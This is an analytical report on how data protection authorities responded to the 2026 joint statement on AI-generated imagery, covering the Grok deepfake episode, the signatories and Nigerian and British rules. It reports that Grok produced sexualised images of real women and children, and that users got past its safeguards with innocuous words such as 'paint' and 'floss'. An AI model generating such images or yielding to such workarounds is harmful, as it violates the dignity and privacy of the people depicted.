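# National regulators' responses to the 2026 joint statement on AI-generated imagery

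## The Grok images and the joint statement of 23 February 2026

On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection authorities published a joint statement about AI systems that produce realistic images and videos of real people without their knowledge and consent. These authorities are public bodies that enforce the law on how organisations use personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. The statement concerned deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI. Its main subject was non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning nude or sexual pictures, real or synthetic, made or shared without the agreement of the person shown.

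The joint statement named no company, but it was clearly a response to the misuse of Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social network X. Over the previous two months, people had used Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and outside estimates put the number of sexualised images in the millions. Several authorities had opened investigations before 23 February, so the joint statement cannot have prompted those.

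### How Grok came to produce the images

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok in November 2023. The most detailed public chronology of what followed is in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the federal privacy regulator, completed in June 2026. Grok began generating images in August 2024, at first with another company's model and from December 2024 with xAI's own, Aurora. In March 2025 xAI extended image generation to @Grok, an account on X that replies to other users' posts. About a month later, users could also ask it to edit existing pictures.

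In July 2025 a stronger model, Grok Imagine, replaced Aurora. It was better at editing, and in particular at preserving the faces in the original photographs, which made the people in edited pictures easier to identify.

Where the images appeared also mattered, because @Grok posted them in public threads, while images from the chatbot inside X, or from Grok's separate app and website, stayed private unless the user shared a link. If a user replied to a stranger's photograph and tagged @Grok with a request, the altered version would appear in the same thread for anyone reading it.

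On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it back on X. Sexualised images of real people spread within days. X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". The companies say their own inquiry began on 28 December. On the same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, estimated to be 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

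xAI restricted Grok in two steps. On 8 January 2026 it blocked @Grok from answering prompts for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it extended the block to the other versions of Grok. X announced that day that it had stopped the Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothes. DW reported that X also said it would "geoblock" some image generation, switching it off for users in places where such images are illegal.

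The Associated Press tried the tools the next morning. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that free users could still reach the editing tool through the "Edit image" button and on Grok's own site and app, and that a free account in California could still produce images of people in bikinis. These results probably differed from the announcement partly because of the subscriber limit's scope. According to the Canadian regulator's chronology, the limit covered requests to @Grok, whereas the button sent people to the separate website.

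### Why a fake image counts as personal data

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that the country's private-sector privacy act applies to synthetic nudes, even though the body shown does not belong to the person whose face appears. The act defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". A deepfake appears to fit that definition even if the scene never took place, because false information about someone is still about that person.

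Spain's national authority, the AEPD, had reached the same view a month before the joint statement. *El uso de imágenes de terceros en sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), its January guide to using other people's pictures in AI systems, explains that a face, voice, tattoo, item of clothing or background can make a person identifiable even without a name. The guide also says that uploading somebody's photograph to an AI system counts as processing personal data, even if the user never shows the result to anyone. The provider may keep copies, generate technical data about the picture or reuse it to improve the service, and the person in the photograph usually won't know which company to ask for deletion.

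The AEPD notes that data protection law generally does not cover what people do in a strictly personal or household setting, with no wider circulation. This exemption can apply to an individual user, but not to a company that runs an image tool as a business.

Two other bodies of law apply to the same pictures, and the differences between the three largely explain who has acted against Grok and how. Suppose a man takes a colleague's holiday photograph from X, has an AI tool remove her clothes, and posts the result. A data protection authority would look mainly at the company behind the tool and whether it had a lawful ground, such as her consent, for using her picture this way. Criminal law deals mainly with the man. Whether he has committed an offence depends on the country. The AEPD states in its guide that cases with clear signs of a crime belong to the police, prosecutors and courts.

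Online-safety law addresses the circulation of illegal or harmful content on platforms. A different public body, such as Ofcom in Britain, usually enforces it. After complaints about Grok, Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, said it would use its powers where material met the legal threshold, including notices that require a service to remove an item. X and Grok must also detect and remove child sexual abuse material in Australia, even if no one has complained about a particular image.

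Regulators can use these routes at the same time. Owen Bennett, a platform regulation specialist interviewed for *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026), expected data protection and online-safety regulators to pursue the same failure, the former as unlawful use of personal data and the latter as a failure to assess and reduce content risks. He thought the data protection authorities had an advantage because their rules were older and they had more practice enforcing them. Data protection law also covers more kinds of images. A fake image of someone taking a bribe falls outside a statute on intimate images, but it is still personal data, and the signatories of the joint statement included "defamatory depictions" among their concerns.

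### What the signatories agreed

The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide association of data protection authorities, coordinated the joint statement through its International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group. According to the Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025), the group became permanent after the Assembly's 2019 conference in Tirana. The authorities of Canada, Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong and Norway co-chair it, and Guernsey's authority runs the secretariat. Members discuss current cross-border issues in closed sessions, train one another, and keep a map of cases that affect more than one country. Each authority still conducts investigations and imposes penalties under its own law.

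Twelve members of the group had signed a similar joint statement in August 2023 on data scraping, the automated copying of personal information from websites. They then discussed with social media companies what those companies were doing to prevent it, and in October 2024 sixteen authorities issued a concluding statement with more specific guidance. A joint statement can therefore lead to more than a year of discussions with industry. The 2026 statement had nearly four times as many signatories as the 2024 one, but they did not promise a second document.

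The *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) takes up less than two pages in the EDPS's copy, followed by seven pages of names. The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU's own institutions and is one of the signatories. The statement covers all organisations that develop or use AI systems for generating content, including businesses that only use an image generator.

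The signatories set out four principles. Organisations should have robust safeguards against the misuse of personal information and the generation of non-consensual intimate imagery, particularly where children appear. They should be open about their systems' capabilities, protections and acceptable uses, and about the consequences of misuse. They should give people an effective and accessible way to request the removal of harmful content involving their personal information, and respond rapidly to those requests. They should also provide stronger safeguards for children, and give children, parents and teachers clear information suited to the child's age.

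The four principles are general, with no deadline in hours for "rapidly" and no test for "robust". The signatories' opening sentence describes the problem as a lack of consent, but the principles leave consent out. They ask companies to prevent misuse without asking them to obtain the agreement of the person in the picture. The signatories acknowledge that legal requirements differ between jurisdictions, which may be why they kept to aims that all 61 could endorse.

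The signatories made one commitment about their own conduct. They "aim to share information" on how they are dealing with the problem, which can include enforcement, policy and education, "as appropriate" and as far as their laws permit. The working group's co-chairs told Jahangir that some laws restrict sharing material such as personal data, but that authorities can discuss the vast majority of compliance work "to some level".

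The signatories put on record that they regard existing privacy law as already covering these images. A company that disagrees can still contest that view before each regulator and in each country's courts. The statement is not binding, created no new offence, power or procedure, and does not require the signatories to act. In Jahangir's article, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, contrasted it with cooperation inside the EU, where the law requires authorities to work together.

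The Nigeria Data Protection Commission and the EDPS both give 23 February 2026 as the statement's release date, but some accounts date it to March. The confusion likely comes from Nigeria's endorsement. The Commission's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), a notice with the same title as the statement, went online on 3 March, and Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria Data Protection Commission endorsed joint statement on AI generated imagery* (2026) records the endorsement under that date.

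### Who signed and who did not

Sixty-one authorities signed the joint statement, although the headline on Jahangir's article says 61 countries. Forty-one are national bodies. Twelve cover a province, state, region, city or financial centre, including four Canadian provinces and two Mexican states. Six come from territories such as Bermuda, Jersey and Hong Kong, and two are EU bodies. Canada accounts for five of the signatures.

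Membership of the Global Privacy Assembly does not explain which authorities signed the statement. Panama's authority and the European Data Protection Board both signed, although the Assembly lists them as observers. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission and South Africa's Information Regulator are listed as full members but did not sign.

In the EU, the national authorities of 13 of the 27 member states signed, including those of France, Germany, Ireland and Italy. The authorities of Sweden, Austria, Denmark and Greece are among those that did not. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities of all 27, also signed, with its chair, Anu Talus, signing on its behalf, according to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. Every EU authority therefore has some connection to the statement, but the Board's signature is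 weaker evidence of what the Swedish authority, for example, intends to do than that authority's own signature would have been.

The only Spanish signatories are the Basque and Catalan authorities, and the only Australian one is Queensland's. These offices deal mainly with public bodies in their own regions, so they would not ordinarily take on a company like X. The Queensland Office of the Information Commissioner's *Data protection authorities issue joint statement on AI-generated imagery and privacy concerns* (2026) mentions "60 other domestic and global privacy authorities", which could suggest that other Australian regulators had joined, but the list contains none. Both countries' national authorities had signed the 2024 statement on scraping, so neither routinely declines to join such statements. A missing signature is also not good evidence of disagreement, since the AEPD had set out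 much the same legal position in its January guide.

The absence of the United States, where xAI has its headquarters, matters most in practice. Zanfir-Fortuna attributed it to the lack of a federal privacy law. That explains why there is no obvious American signatory, but two American agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the California Privacy Protection Agency, belong to the Assembly and did not sign.

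Regulators in Britain, Canada, Australia and several EU countries had earlier investigated Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, in parallel. The working group's co-chairs consider that effort a partial success because Clearview left the Canadian market, although a British fine of £7.5 million was still before the courts in February 2026. But Zanfir-Fortuna concluded from the case that enforcement abroad is "virtually impossible" without help from the authorities in the company's own country. X is easier to reach because it has a presence in Europe, which Clearview claimed not to have, and its lead regulator there, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, is among the 61 signatories.

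## What the authorities said when they signed

At least ten of the 61 signatories announced the joint statement using all or part of the same press release, almost unchanged. The working group that coordinated the statement probably supplied the release. The announcements are most informative where they differ from it, because those authorities chose to write something different.

### The common press release

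Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, added nothing to the common text. Its version, *International Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on Privacy Risks* (2026), contains the four principles in full, the signatories' particular concern about children and a line about sharing information.

The release, however, omits several points from the joint statement. The signatories had warned that making non-consensual intimate imagery can be a crime in many jurisdictions, listed "defamatory depictions" among the harms, and called on organisations to approach regulators on their own initiative. The warning about crime may have been left out because such offences are mostly outside these authorities' remit.

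Switzerland's Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner used the same text in *Joint statement on AI-generated images* (2026). The Gibraltar Regulatory Authority also used it, and Your Gibraltar TV, a local broadcaster, reprinted the authority's announcement as *International Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on Privacy Risks*. The EDPS posted only the opening paragraphs, with a copy of the joint statement. The Belgian DPA's *Privacy Risks of AI-Generated Imagery* (2026) shortens the text and adds one clause, in which the authority calls privacy-friendly AI and the protection of minors' data important concerns.

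A few authorities republished the joint statement. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner published the full text with a short introduction but no comment from the commissioner, Michael Webster. Peru published a Spanish translation, *Comunicado conjunto sobre las imágenes generadas por IA* (Gobierno del Perú, 2026). The translators changed "privacy" in the title to "personal data protection", and translated "real individuals" as "identifiable people". Both changes bring the wording closer to that of data protection law.

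Some announcements came after the day of signing. Poland's authority, UODO, published a summary, *Images Generated by AI and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), on 24 February. Argentina's national government website did not report the signing until 12 March, 17 days later, according to a circular by the law firm Beccar Varela, *Joint statement by the AAPI and international authorities on privacy* (2026).

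A late or bare announcement is weak evidence that an authority doesn't care about the subject. Webster added nothing to New Zealand's announcement, but RNZ's *AI and privacy* (2026) reported that he had recently called for changes to the country's laws to better protect New Zealanders.

### William Malcolm's comments for the ICO

Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began its release, *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026), with the opening of the common release. It then added two paragraphs from William Malcolm, its executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, who had signed the joint statement for the UK. Malcolm begins by saying that people should be able to benefit from AI without fearing for their "identity, dignity or safety".

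The joint statement had closed with a similar list: "privacy, dignity, safety, and other fundamental rights". Malcolm kept dignity and safety but replaced privacy with identity. He didn't explain the change, which makes no difference to what the ICO can enforce. "Identity" suits deepfakes better than "privacy" does, because someone whose face appears in a fake nude has lost control over how other people see her, even though the picture reveals no true fact about her body.

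Malcolm also asked for "meaningful safeguards to ensure autonomy, transparency, and control". Transparency is one of the four principles, but autonomy and control are not in the joint statement. They are closer to the idea that people should have a say in whether anyone uses their picture at all. He did not specify how a company should give them that say.

Malcolm argued for safeguards partly on commercial grounds, calling public trust "foundational" to the successful adoption of AI. The signatories had not made this argument, although they said they wanted to encourage "innovative and privacy-protective AI".

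He added that joint initiatives "help provide regulatory certainty". That seems partly right. A company that offers an image generator in several countries now knows that 61 authorities regard existing law as covering pictures of real people, but not how quickly it must respond to takedown requests or which safeguards would satisfy the ICO.

Malcolm ended by promising to "take action to protect the public" where the ICO finds that organisations have not met their obligations. Those must be obligations under existing British law. Malcolm did not say what the action would be.

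The ICO was already investigating Grok, which makes the promise somewhat more credible. But Malcolm did not mention that investigation, X, children or even images. Almost everything he said could have applied to a joint statement about another use of AI.

### Nigeria's two texts

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission announced its endorsement in a notice on its website and in a press statement. The two texts are quite different in tone and legal content.

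In the website notice, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission calls the joint statement a "global directive", although it is not binding. The word could easily mislead a Nigerian company, because the Commission's own rules for applying the country's data protection act are also called a directive. The Commission also uses stronger language than the signatories did. They said their principles "should guide" organisations, but the Commission describes them as "demanding" safeguards from AI developers and says the developers' systems must be in "strict accordance" with privacy rules.

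The signatories asked organisations to respond rapidly to requests to remove harmful content, but the Commission wrote of "rapid removal". This changes the substance, because a company can respond rapidly by refusing a request. The Commission also left the principle on extra safeguards for children out of its list of expectations, though it mentioned the risks to children earlier in the notice. Although its language is firm, the notice does not refer to any Nigerian law.

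The press statement contains that reference. Babatunde Bamigboye, the Commission's head of legal, enforcement and regulations, signed the statement. *NDPC Joins 60 Global Data Authorities to Tackle Privacy Risks* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026) dates it to Tuesday 3 March, the day the website notice went online. The fullest account is Nairametrics' *NDPC joins 60 global DPAs to tackle AI-generated image abuse*.

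According to Nairametrics, Bamigboye presented the endorsement as a sign of the need for "stronger regulatory vigilance" and as one of several steps Nigeria was taking on AI. Vincent Olatunji, who heads the Commission, had directed that audit returns filed under the Nigeria Data Protection Act serve as a benchmark for responsible use of AI. Organisations the Commission classes as "of major importance" will have to show in those returns that their AI systems handle personal data as the act requires. Bamigboye also pointed to the Commission's rules on building privacy into AI tools from the design stage, and to the national AI strategy.

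Tech Digest's *NDPC joins 60 global regulators to endorse AI imagery privacy protection* has nearly the same wording on all these points, so the link to Nigerian law almost certainly comes from the Commission and not from a journalist's research.

Bamigboye's press statement said the joint statement "calls on" organisations to act, which is milder than the website's term, "global directive". The press statement is still the better guide to what the Commission might do, because it names a law and a procedure. The joint statement has no legal force, so compliance with it can't be checked, but anyone can later ask whether the Commission used the audit returns to examine AI systems.

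The press statement has limits as evidence, however. Olatunji's direction covers AI in data processing generally, and nothing in the reports suggests special attention to image generators. Aimuengheuwa wrote that Olatunji had "now" given the direction, but Bamigboye did not attribute it to the joint statement, and the timing alone doesn't establish a cause. Nairametrics and Tech Digest mentioned an enforcement case alongside the endorsement, but it was a February investigation of the shopping platform Temu over matters such as online surveillance and the transfer of personal data abroad.

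### How firmly the signatories promised to cooperate

The common press release kept the signatories' cautious promise that they "aim to share information", but dropped the limits they had attached to it.

Some announcements went further than the agreed wording. Guernsey's Office of the Data Protection Authority wrote in *Guernsey joins International Data Protection Authorities in signing Joint Statement* that the signatories "commit to sharing" information. This is surprising because the office runs the working group's secretariat and would have known that wording well.

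The EDPB wrote that the signatories "will join efforts" against a global risk, but in the next sentence it returned to the aim of sharing information. Manx Radio's *The Isle of Man unites with Guernsey and Jersey regulators raising concerns* reported that international regulators would continue to "coordinate enforcement activity". Someone who heard only that report might expect the 61 authorities to run cases together, which they had not agreed to do.

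These differences probably arose when press officers and reporters shortened a hedged sentence. There is no sign that Guernsey or the EDPB negotiated a stronger commitment. The joint statement's wording is the only version that all 61 authorities accepted, so it should settle any question about what they promised.

The EDPB's summary also left out detail. It reduced the four principles to short headings, and the one on removal requests became "effective and accessible mechanisms to protect individuals". This omitted that people should be able to ask for a picture's removal and that companies should answer quickly. The EDPB explained its signature as part of its contribution to the global dialogue on data protection, which is included in its work programme for 2026–2027. It announced no plans concerning image generators.

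Several authorities also took credit for the joint statement. Hong Kong's authority, the PCPD, wrote in *Privacy Commissioner Interviewed by Media to Explain the Global Joint Statement* (2026), a notice about a radio interview with its commissioner, that it had "initiated the joint action" as co-chair of the working group. A day earlier, the PCPD's *AI-Generated Harmful Imagery Raises Concerns Worldwide* (2026) had credited the group as a whole. *Misuse of AI to generate non-consensual intimate images* (2026), a summary by the Colombian law firm OlarteMoure, says that Colombia's regulator led an initiative within the group, and Guernsey's commissioner, Brent Homan, spoke of the privilege of helping to coordinate it. All three authorities are co-chairs, so the accounts may well be compatible, but they are poor evidence of whose idea the statement was.

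### What individual commissioners added

Most commissioners who commented on the signing focused on children. Michael Harvey, the privacy commissioner of British Columbia, gave the most developed reason. In the province's release, OIPC BC (2026), he said that these images take away people's control over "their own stories", and that fabricated pictures directly threaten a child's developing "sense of identity and agency". Malcolm also brought up identity, but Harvey explained better why it matters. A teenager is still working out who she is, partly through how her classmates see her, and she lacks the established life and reputation that an adult can set against a fake image.

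Harvey's office also said it was setting up a team dedicated to emerging technologies, whose advice would cover AI-generated imagery. It said it would keep pressing for legal changes to meet children's needs.

Alexander White, Queensland's privacy commissioner, mostly restated the shared text but specified the damage as "reputational and emotional harm" from bullying and exploitation. The Queensland Office of the Information Commissioner then reprinted the joint statement in full, so its readers saw the warning about criminal offences that the common release had left out.

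Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, Ada Chung, described the problem as "indecent or malicious" pictures, which covers more than nudity. She also called the four principles "fundamental international principles". The signatories had written only "fundamental principles" and added that legal requirements vary between jurisdictions. Adding "international" makes four broad recommendations sound more like settled international law than they are.

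Brent Homan told Guernsey Press, in *ODPA joins global push to tackle harm of AI images* (2026), that manipulated pictures had existed for years but "the accuracy and the believability" were new. He contrasted deceptive fakes with satire, a subject absent from the joint statement, and gave the example of a recent cover of *The Economist* that showed Donald Trump shirtless on a polar bear. He said the authorities were concerned with less clear cases.

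Judging political images by whether people would believe them is sensible, and it would leave cartoonists alone. The test works less well for the pictures that led to the joint statement. A woman will be humiliated by a fake nude picture of her even if everyone in her office knows it is fake. Believability makes many deepfakes more harmful, but it can't be the only test for intimate ones.

Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man also addressed the public, which the other 58 signatories had not done in the joint statement. The three islands are Crown Dependencies, self-governing territories that belong to the British Crown but are not part of the UK. Their authorities issued joint advice alongside the statement, which Guernsey's Office of the Data Protection Authority published as the *Crown Dependency Data Protection Advisory*. They recommended that people check who can see their posts, avoid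 sharing many pictures of children, and take care with AI tools that ask for photographs or voice recordings. They also warned that a company may be unable to delete every copy of what a user uploads.

Such advice would have helped only some of the people in the Grok images. Tighter settings stop strangers from seeing a person's own posts, but not pictures of them that a friend, an employer or a newspaper has published. The three authorities acknowledged that legal responsibility lies with the organisations that design and use the systems.

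The three island authorities also brought up consent, which the four principles leave out. They advised anyone who wants to use another person's information to generate content to tell that person first and ask whether they are happy with it. They were also more direct about criminal law than the signatories as a group, telling readers that making indecent images of children is an offence whether or not AI is involved.

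### Announcements as evidence

The announcements are reasonably good evidence of priorities. The Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *International Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on Privacy Risks* (2026) follows the common release with the office's plans for 2026–2028, which focus on AI in schools. The office promised "strong enforcement action" where it identifies risks to children. Alberta's commissioner appended a list of seven items of earlier work from 2023 to 2025, including advice on AI in healthcare and proposals for an AI law (Alberta OIPC, 2026). Alberta had clearly been working on AI for years, but none of the items, as the office describes them, is specifically about images of real people, and the list contains no sign that the office had worked on deepfakes before it signed.

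Official statements can also show which powers an authority believes it has. In August, the Philippines' National Privacy Commission, another signatory, warned that using real people's faces in AI-generated images counts as processing personal data, and that doing so without a lawful basis may lead to criminal, civil and administrative liability, according to MLex's *Philippines' privacy watchdog warns over AI likenesses* (2026). Companies now know how the Commission interprets its law, though a court could disagree.

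Even an undisputed power may have little effect. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, told RNZ that a tribunal can award compensation for breaches of the country's Privacy Act, but the sums typically make no difference to huge social media and AI companies. She welcomed the discussion between regulators but thought real change would have to "come from Parliament".

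An announcement is a particularly poor guide to whether an authority is already acting. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said in his office's *Global joint statement by data protection and privacy authorities on AI-generated imagery* (2026) that deepfakes threaten people's "fundamental right to privacy" and that regulators were working together. He promised no enforcement and mentioned no case. But on 15 January his office had announced, in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026), that it was widening an existing investigation of X to cover Grok's images and opening another into xAI. Dufresne's office completed its investigation four months after the February releases, although those releases alone made Malcolm, who promised action, seem much closer to acting.

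## National rules and guidance behind the endorsements

Babatunde Bamigboye announced Nigeria's endorsement in March 2026, citing rules that were already in force. Nigeria's data protection act dates from 2023. The Commission's detailed directive on applying it took effect on 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commission's General Application and Implementation Directive* (2025). That was three months before xAI added the "Edit Image" button to X. In Britain, the ICO had begun supervising the largest AI developers in 2025. Most of what these two countries ask of a company with an image generator predates the joint statement, and the later documents mainly concern how regulators will use older law.

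### Who has to comply in Nigeria

Nigeria's *Data Protection Act 2023* contains the main duties. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) set out the detail in its binding *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025*. Where the two conflict, the act prevails.

The Directive treats a company as operating in Nigeria if it targets people there, even if it has no office in the country. It sorts organisations "of major importance" into three classes. The top class includes multinational companies, the owners of public social media apps, and any other organisation that handles the personal data of more than 5,000 people in six months. X would belong in this class because it owns a public social media app. An image generator could pass the 5,000-person threshold quickly, because the people in uploaded photographs presumably count as well as the users.

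Nigeria's act exempts strictly personal use, as the Spanish guide does, but Article 6 of the Directive holds people accountable for conduct that puts someone else's privacy at risk, such as sharing personal data with "any person or platform for any reason". A man who uploads a colleague's photograph to an undressing tool is sharing her data with a platform, even if he keeps the result to himself. He could still argue in court that a directive cannot narrow an exemption in the act.

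### Consent and indecent images

Consent, which the joint statement's four principles leave out, is central to Nigerian law. A company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. A commercial image generator would probably rely on consent or on its "legitimate interests", meaning a purpose of its own that does not override the rights of the person concerned. Section 25 of the act rules out legitimate interests where that person would not reasonably expect the use. A woman who posts a holiday photograph does not expect a company to help strangers make a nude image of her from it. The company would therefore need her consent, and under section 26 her silence does not count as consent.

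Personal data must also be accurate and "not misleading". The NDPC defines "not misleading" as a "trustworthy representation" of the person concerned, among other things. A realistic fake nude clearly fails that test. An obvious cartoon or a prominently labelled fake is a harder case because it may not mislead anyone.

Article 42 of the Directive is the provision most relevant to the Grok images. Under it, using personal data to "portray, project or propagate indecent acts" breaches the act's principle of fairness, even if the person agreed at first. This goes well beyond the joint statement, whose signatories objected to images made without consent. Read literally, Article 42 also covers adult images that everyone involved wanted. But the Directive doesn't define "indecent", so a company could reasonably dispute whether the term covers Grok's pictures of people in bikinis.

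### Nigeria's rules and the four principles

The Nigerian rules on safeguards are much more specific than the joint statement. Under section 28 of the act, a company must carry out a privacy impact assessment, a written study of a product's privacy risks, before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The Directive makes the assessment compulsory for highly personal data, for data about vulnerable people and for new technology that may pose a significant risk to privacy. An image editor that works on photographs of strangers would probably meet all three conditions. A data protection officer accredited by the Commission must sign the assessment, and the company must submit it to the Commission before processing begins.

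The assessment must include measures for "privacy by design and by default", meaning that the company builds protection into the product from the start and switches it on for users. The NDPC lists seven principles for this. Most of them, such as preventing harm instead of repairing it afterwards, fit image generators well. "Full functionality" fits less well, because it means that no function of a product should be sacrificed for another, and xAI's eventual remedy was to remove functions.

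The Commission can cite Article 43, which covers AI by name, in answer to a company that relies on full functionality. Companies must consider testing an AI tool in a low-risk setting, revise it and test it again until the results are satisfactory, and "wholly discard" it if they cannot reduce the risk to privacy. They must keep monitoring the tool after launch. Such testing might have caught the harmless-looking words that users relied on to get past Grok's safeguards.

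Article 32 requires companies to take measures to prevent people from using their platforms to breach someone's privacy. If the Commission notifies a company that a user is doing so, the company must restrict that user immediately while the Commission investigates. A company that ignores the Commission's directions becomes liable as if it had committed the breach itself.

This procedure suits a case against a persistent individual offender better than the Grok case, in which a great many people used the same feature and the sensible remedy was to change it. The Commission can also rely only on credible documentary or electronic records to decide that a breach occurred. Images that @Grok posted in public threads would be easy to document, but images that people made in Grok's separate app would be harder to document unless a victim or the company handed them over.

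Transparency is weaker for the people in the pictures than for the users. A company that obtains somebody's data from a third party must normally inform that person, but section 27 makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company running an image generator could easily claim the exception if it has no contact details for the people in uploaded photographs. The Directive does call for companies to disclose their technology's capabilities and risks, and how they reduce those risks, which is close to the signatories' request for openness about capabilities and protections.

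The act gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay" if the company has no lawful ground for keeping it. If the company has published the data or passed it on, the Directive also requires the company to make sure third parties erase their copies. There are exceptions for freedom of expression and the public interest.

The Directive also contains a standard form for complaining directly to a company. The complainant describes the violation, ticks boxes for matters such as unauthorised use of data, breach of a child's privacy or reputational loss, and sets a time limit. The company must decide by that date or within 30 days, whichever is earlier. The joint statement sets no deadline. But 30 days is slow for a sexual image that may spread within hours, and the company only has to make a decision by then, so it could still refuse. A victim would do better to set a much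 shorter limit, and can go to the Commission without using the form first.

Companies that rely on consent need a parent's agreement to use a child's data and must have a suitable way to verify age. Article 20 of the Directive also bars anyone from seeking, giving or accepting consent in circumstances that may lead to violations of children's rights, so a parent could not validly approve a sexualised picture of their child. Companies that use AI must take children's rights into account when they design it. These duties are reasonably close to the stronger safeguards in the joint statement, but they contain little about explaining an image tool to children, parents and teachers.

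### How an audit return could reveal a risky tool

In March, Vincent Olatunji directed that audit returns serve as a benchmark for responsible use of AI. Whether this benchmark works for image generators depends on what the returns contain.

Companies in the top two classes must file a return every year, generally by 31 March, through an outside firm that the Commission licenses to check compliance. Suppose a photo app with 60,000 Nigerian users adds an AI editor in November. In its return the following March, the company answers whether it introduced new technology in the past year and whether it considered the act when designing and testing that technology. It then ticks the statements that apply to it, such as that the technology "may significantly impact" people's privacy. It also reports how many complaints it has received and how many compliance notices the Commission has sent it.

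None of these questions mentions AI or images. One covers safeguards for children, but it applies only to companies that offer services to children. A company whose app is restricted to adults could truthfully skip it, even if users upload pictures of schoolgirls.

The attachments to the return are more promising. Article 43 requires a company that uses AI to attach its design limits and its privacy impact assessment. The assessment template includes questions about whose data the company will use and whether the processing might exceed its intended scope. An honest answer to the second would have to mention undressing, since users have done this with other editors. The template also has a section on harm to other rights, including human dignity, and ends with a choice between going ahead, modifying the processing and stopping it.

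But the template seems designed for leaks and fraud. A company can rate a risk as "remote" if the information is "lawfully in the public domain", which describes most photographs on X. The most serious level of harm covers cases where people may lose their lives or livelihoods, or where the data includes passwords and similar credentials. Humiliation does not appear in the definitions. A company could therefore complete the form in good faith and still conclude that its image editor is low risk.

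The Commission is thus most likely to identify a risky tool from an audit return if someone there reads the attachments with image abuse in mind and asks for more information. It can demand this after a company files. It can also replace the form, and adding a few direct questions would help, such as whether a product can edit photographs of real people, whether it can produce nudity, and how many removal requests the company has received.

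The annual schedule is a larger problem, because a return due on 31 March would reach the Commission more than three months after the "Edit Image" button launched in late December, and the button caused harm within days. The impact assessment should arrive before launch, so it gives better early warning about a new tool, provided that the company recognises the risk and files one.

Organisations in the lowest class, which includes those with data on between 200 and 1,000 people, do not have to file returns if they renew their registration each year. A small nudification app could fall into that class, and an anonymous operator abroad is unlikely to register at all. The returns are therefore more useful for watching large companies such as X than for finding dedicated nudification apps.

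Olatunji's direction came four weeks before the March 2026 deadline, leaving companies little time to change what they filed. Companies already had to file the returns and attach documents about AI, so the direction added less than it appeared to, although Osasome, in a feature on the Commission's response to AI abuse, called it a shift from advisory guidance to "measurable, enforceable compliance". Any change will be in what the Commission does with the filings. Outsiders may find that hard to check, since the Directive provides for a public register of companies but not for publication of their returns.

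### Penalties and later action in Nigeria

The law firm Templars' *Navigating the Enforcement Framework under the Data Protection Act 2023* (2023) puts the maximum fine for an organisation of major importance at 10 million naira (less than 10,000 US dollars) or 2% of its annual gross revenue, whichever is higher. For other organisations, the maximum is 2 million naira or 2%, whichever is higher. DNL Legal and Style, a Nigerian legal publication, specifies that the 2% applies to revenue from Nigeria. For a major organisation, the percentage therefore exceeds the fixed amount only if it earns more than 500 million naira there, so a global company with modest Nigerian sales would risk very little.

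Late filing costs even less, with a surcharge of half the filing fee, so a company in the top class with data on 50,000 people or more would pay an extra 500,000 naira. DNL Legal and Style also mentions a one-year prison term where the organisation is not of major importance, and asks who in a company would serve it.

The Commission's orders could hurt a large company more than its fines. According to Templars, the Commission can warn a company, require it to comply with a person's request, and order it to stop processing specified data. The Directive adds that a company that neglects its impact assessment may face restrictions on the platforms where it deals with the public. The Directive also confirms that the Commission can issue a temporary order, particularly where money would not repair the harm. Such an order seems well suited to intimate images, because compensation months later does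 not undo their circulation.

Osasome wrote that the Commission had "stepped up decisive action" against abuses of AI, but named no company that it had investigated or punished over deepfakes. According to the article, the Commission is pushing for measures including faster takedowns, disclosure of training data, and strong penalties for those who enable abuse. It also teaches young people about online safety through Privacy Clubs and an Adopt-a-School programme. These programmes fit the principle on children better than the legal texts do, because they aim to explain the risks directly to children.

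Osasome describes the biometric identifiers in deepfakes as sensitive data that requires explicit consent. Under section 30 of the act, however, consent is only one of nine grounds for using sensitive data. The other eight, such as medical care and legal claims, would rarely help a commercial image generator.

Bamigboye also cited the National AI Strategy. Bosun Tijani, the communications minister, led its development, and Osasome describes it as a blueprint for balancing innovation with safety, rights and trust. The strategy guides the government but does not create duties for companies, so the Commission would have to rely on the act and the Directive to act against an image generator.

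### The ICO's October 2026 report

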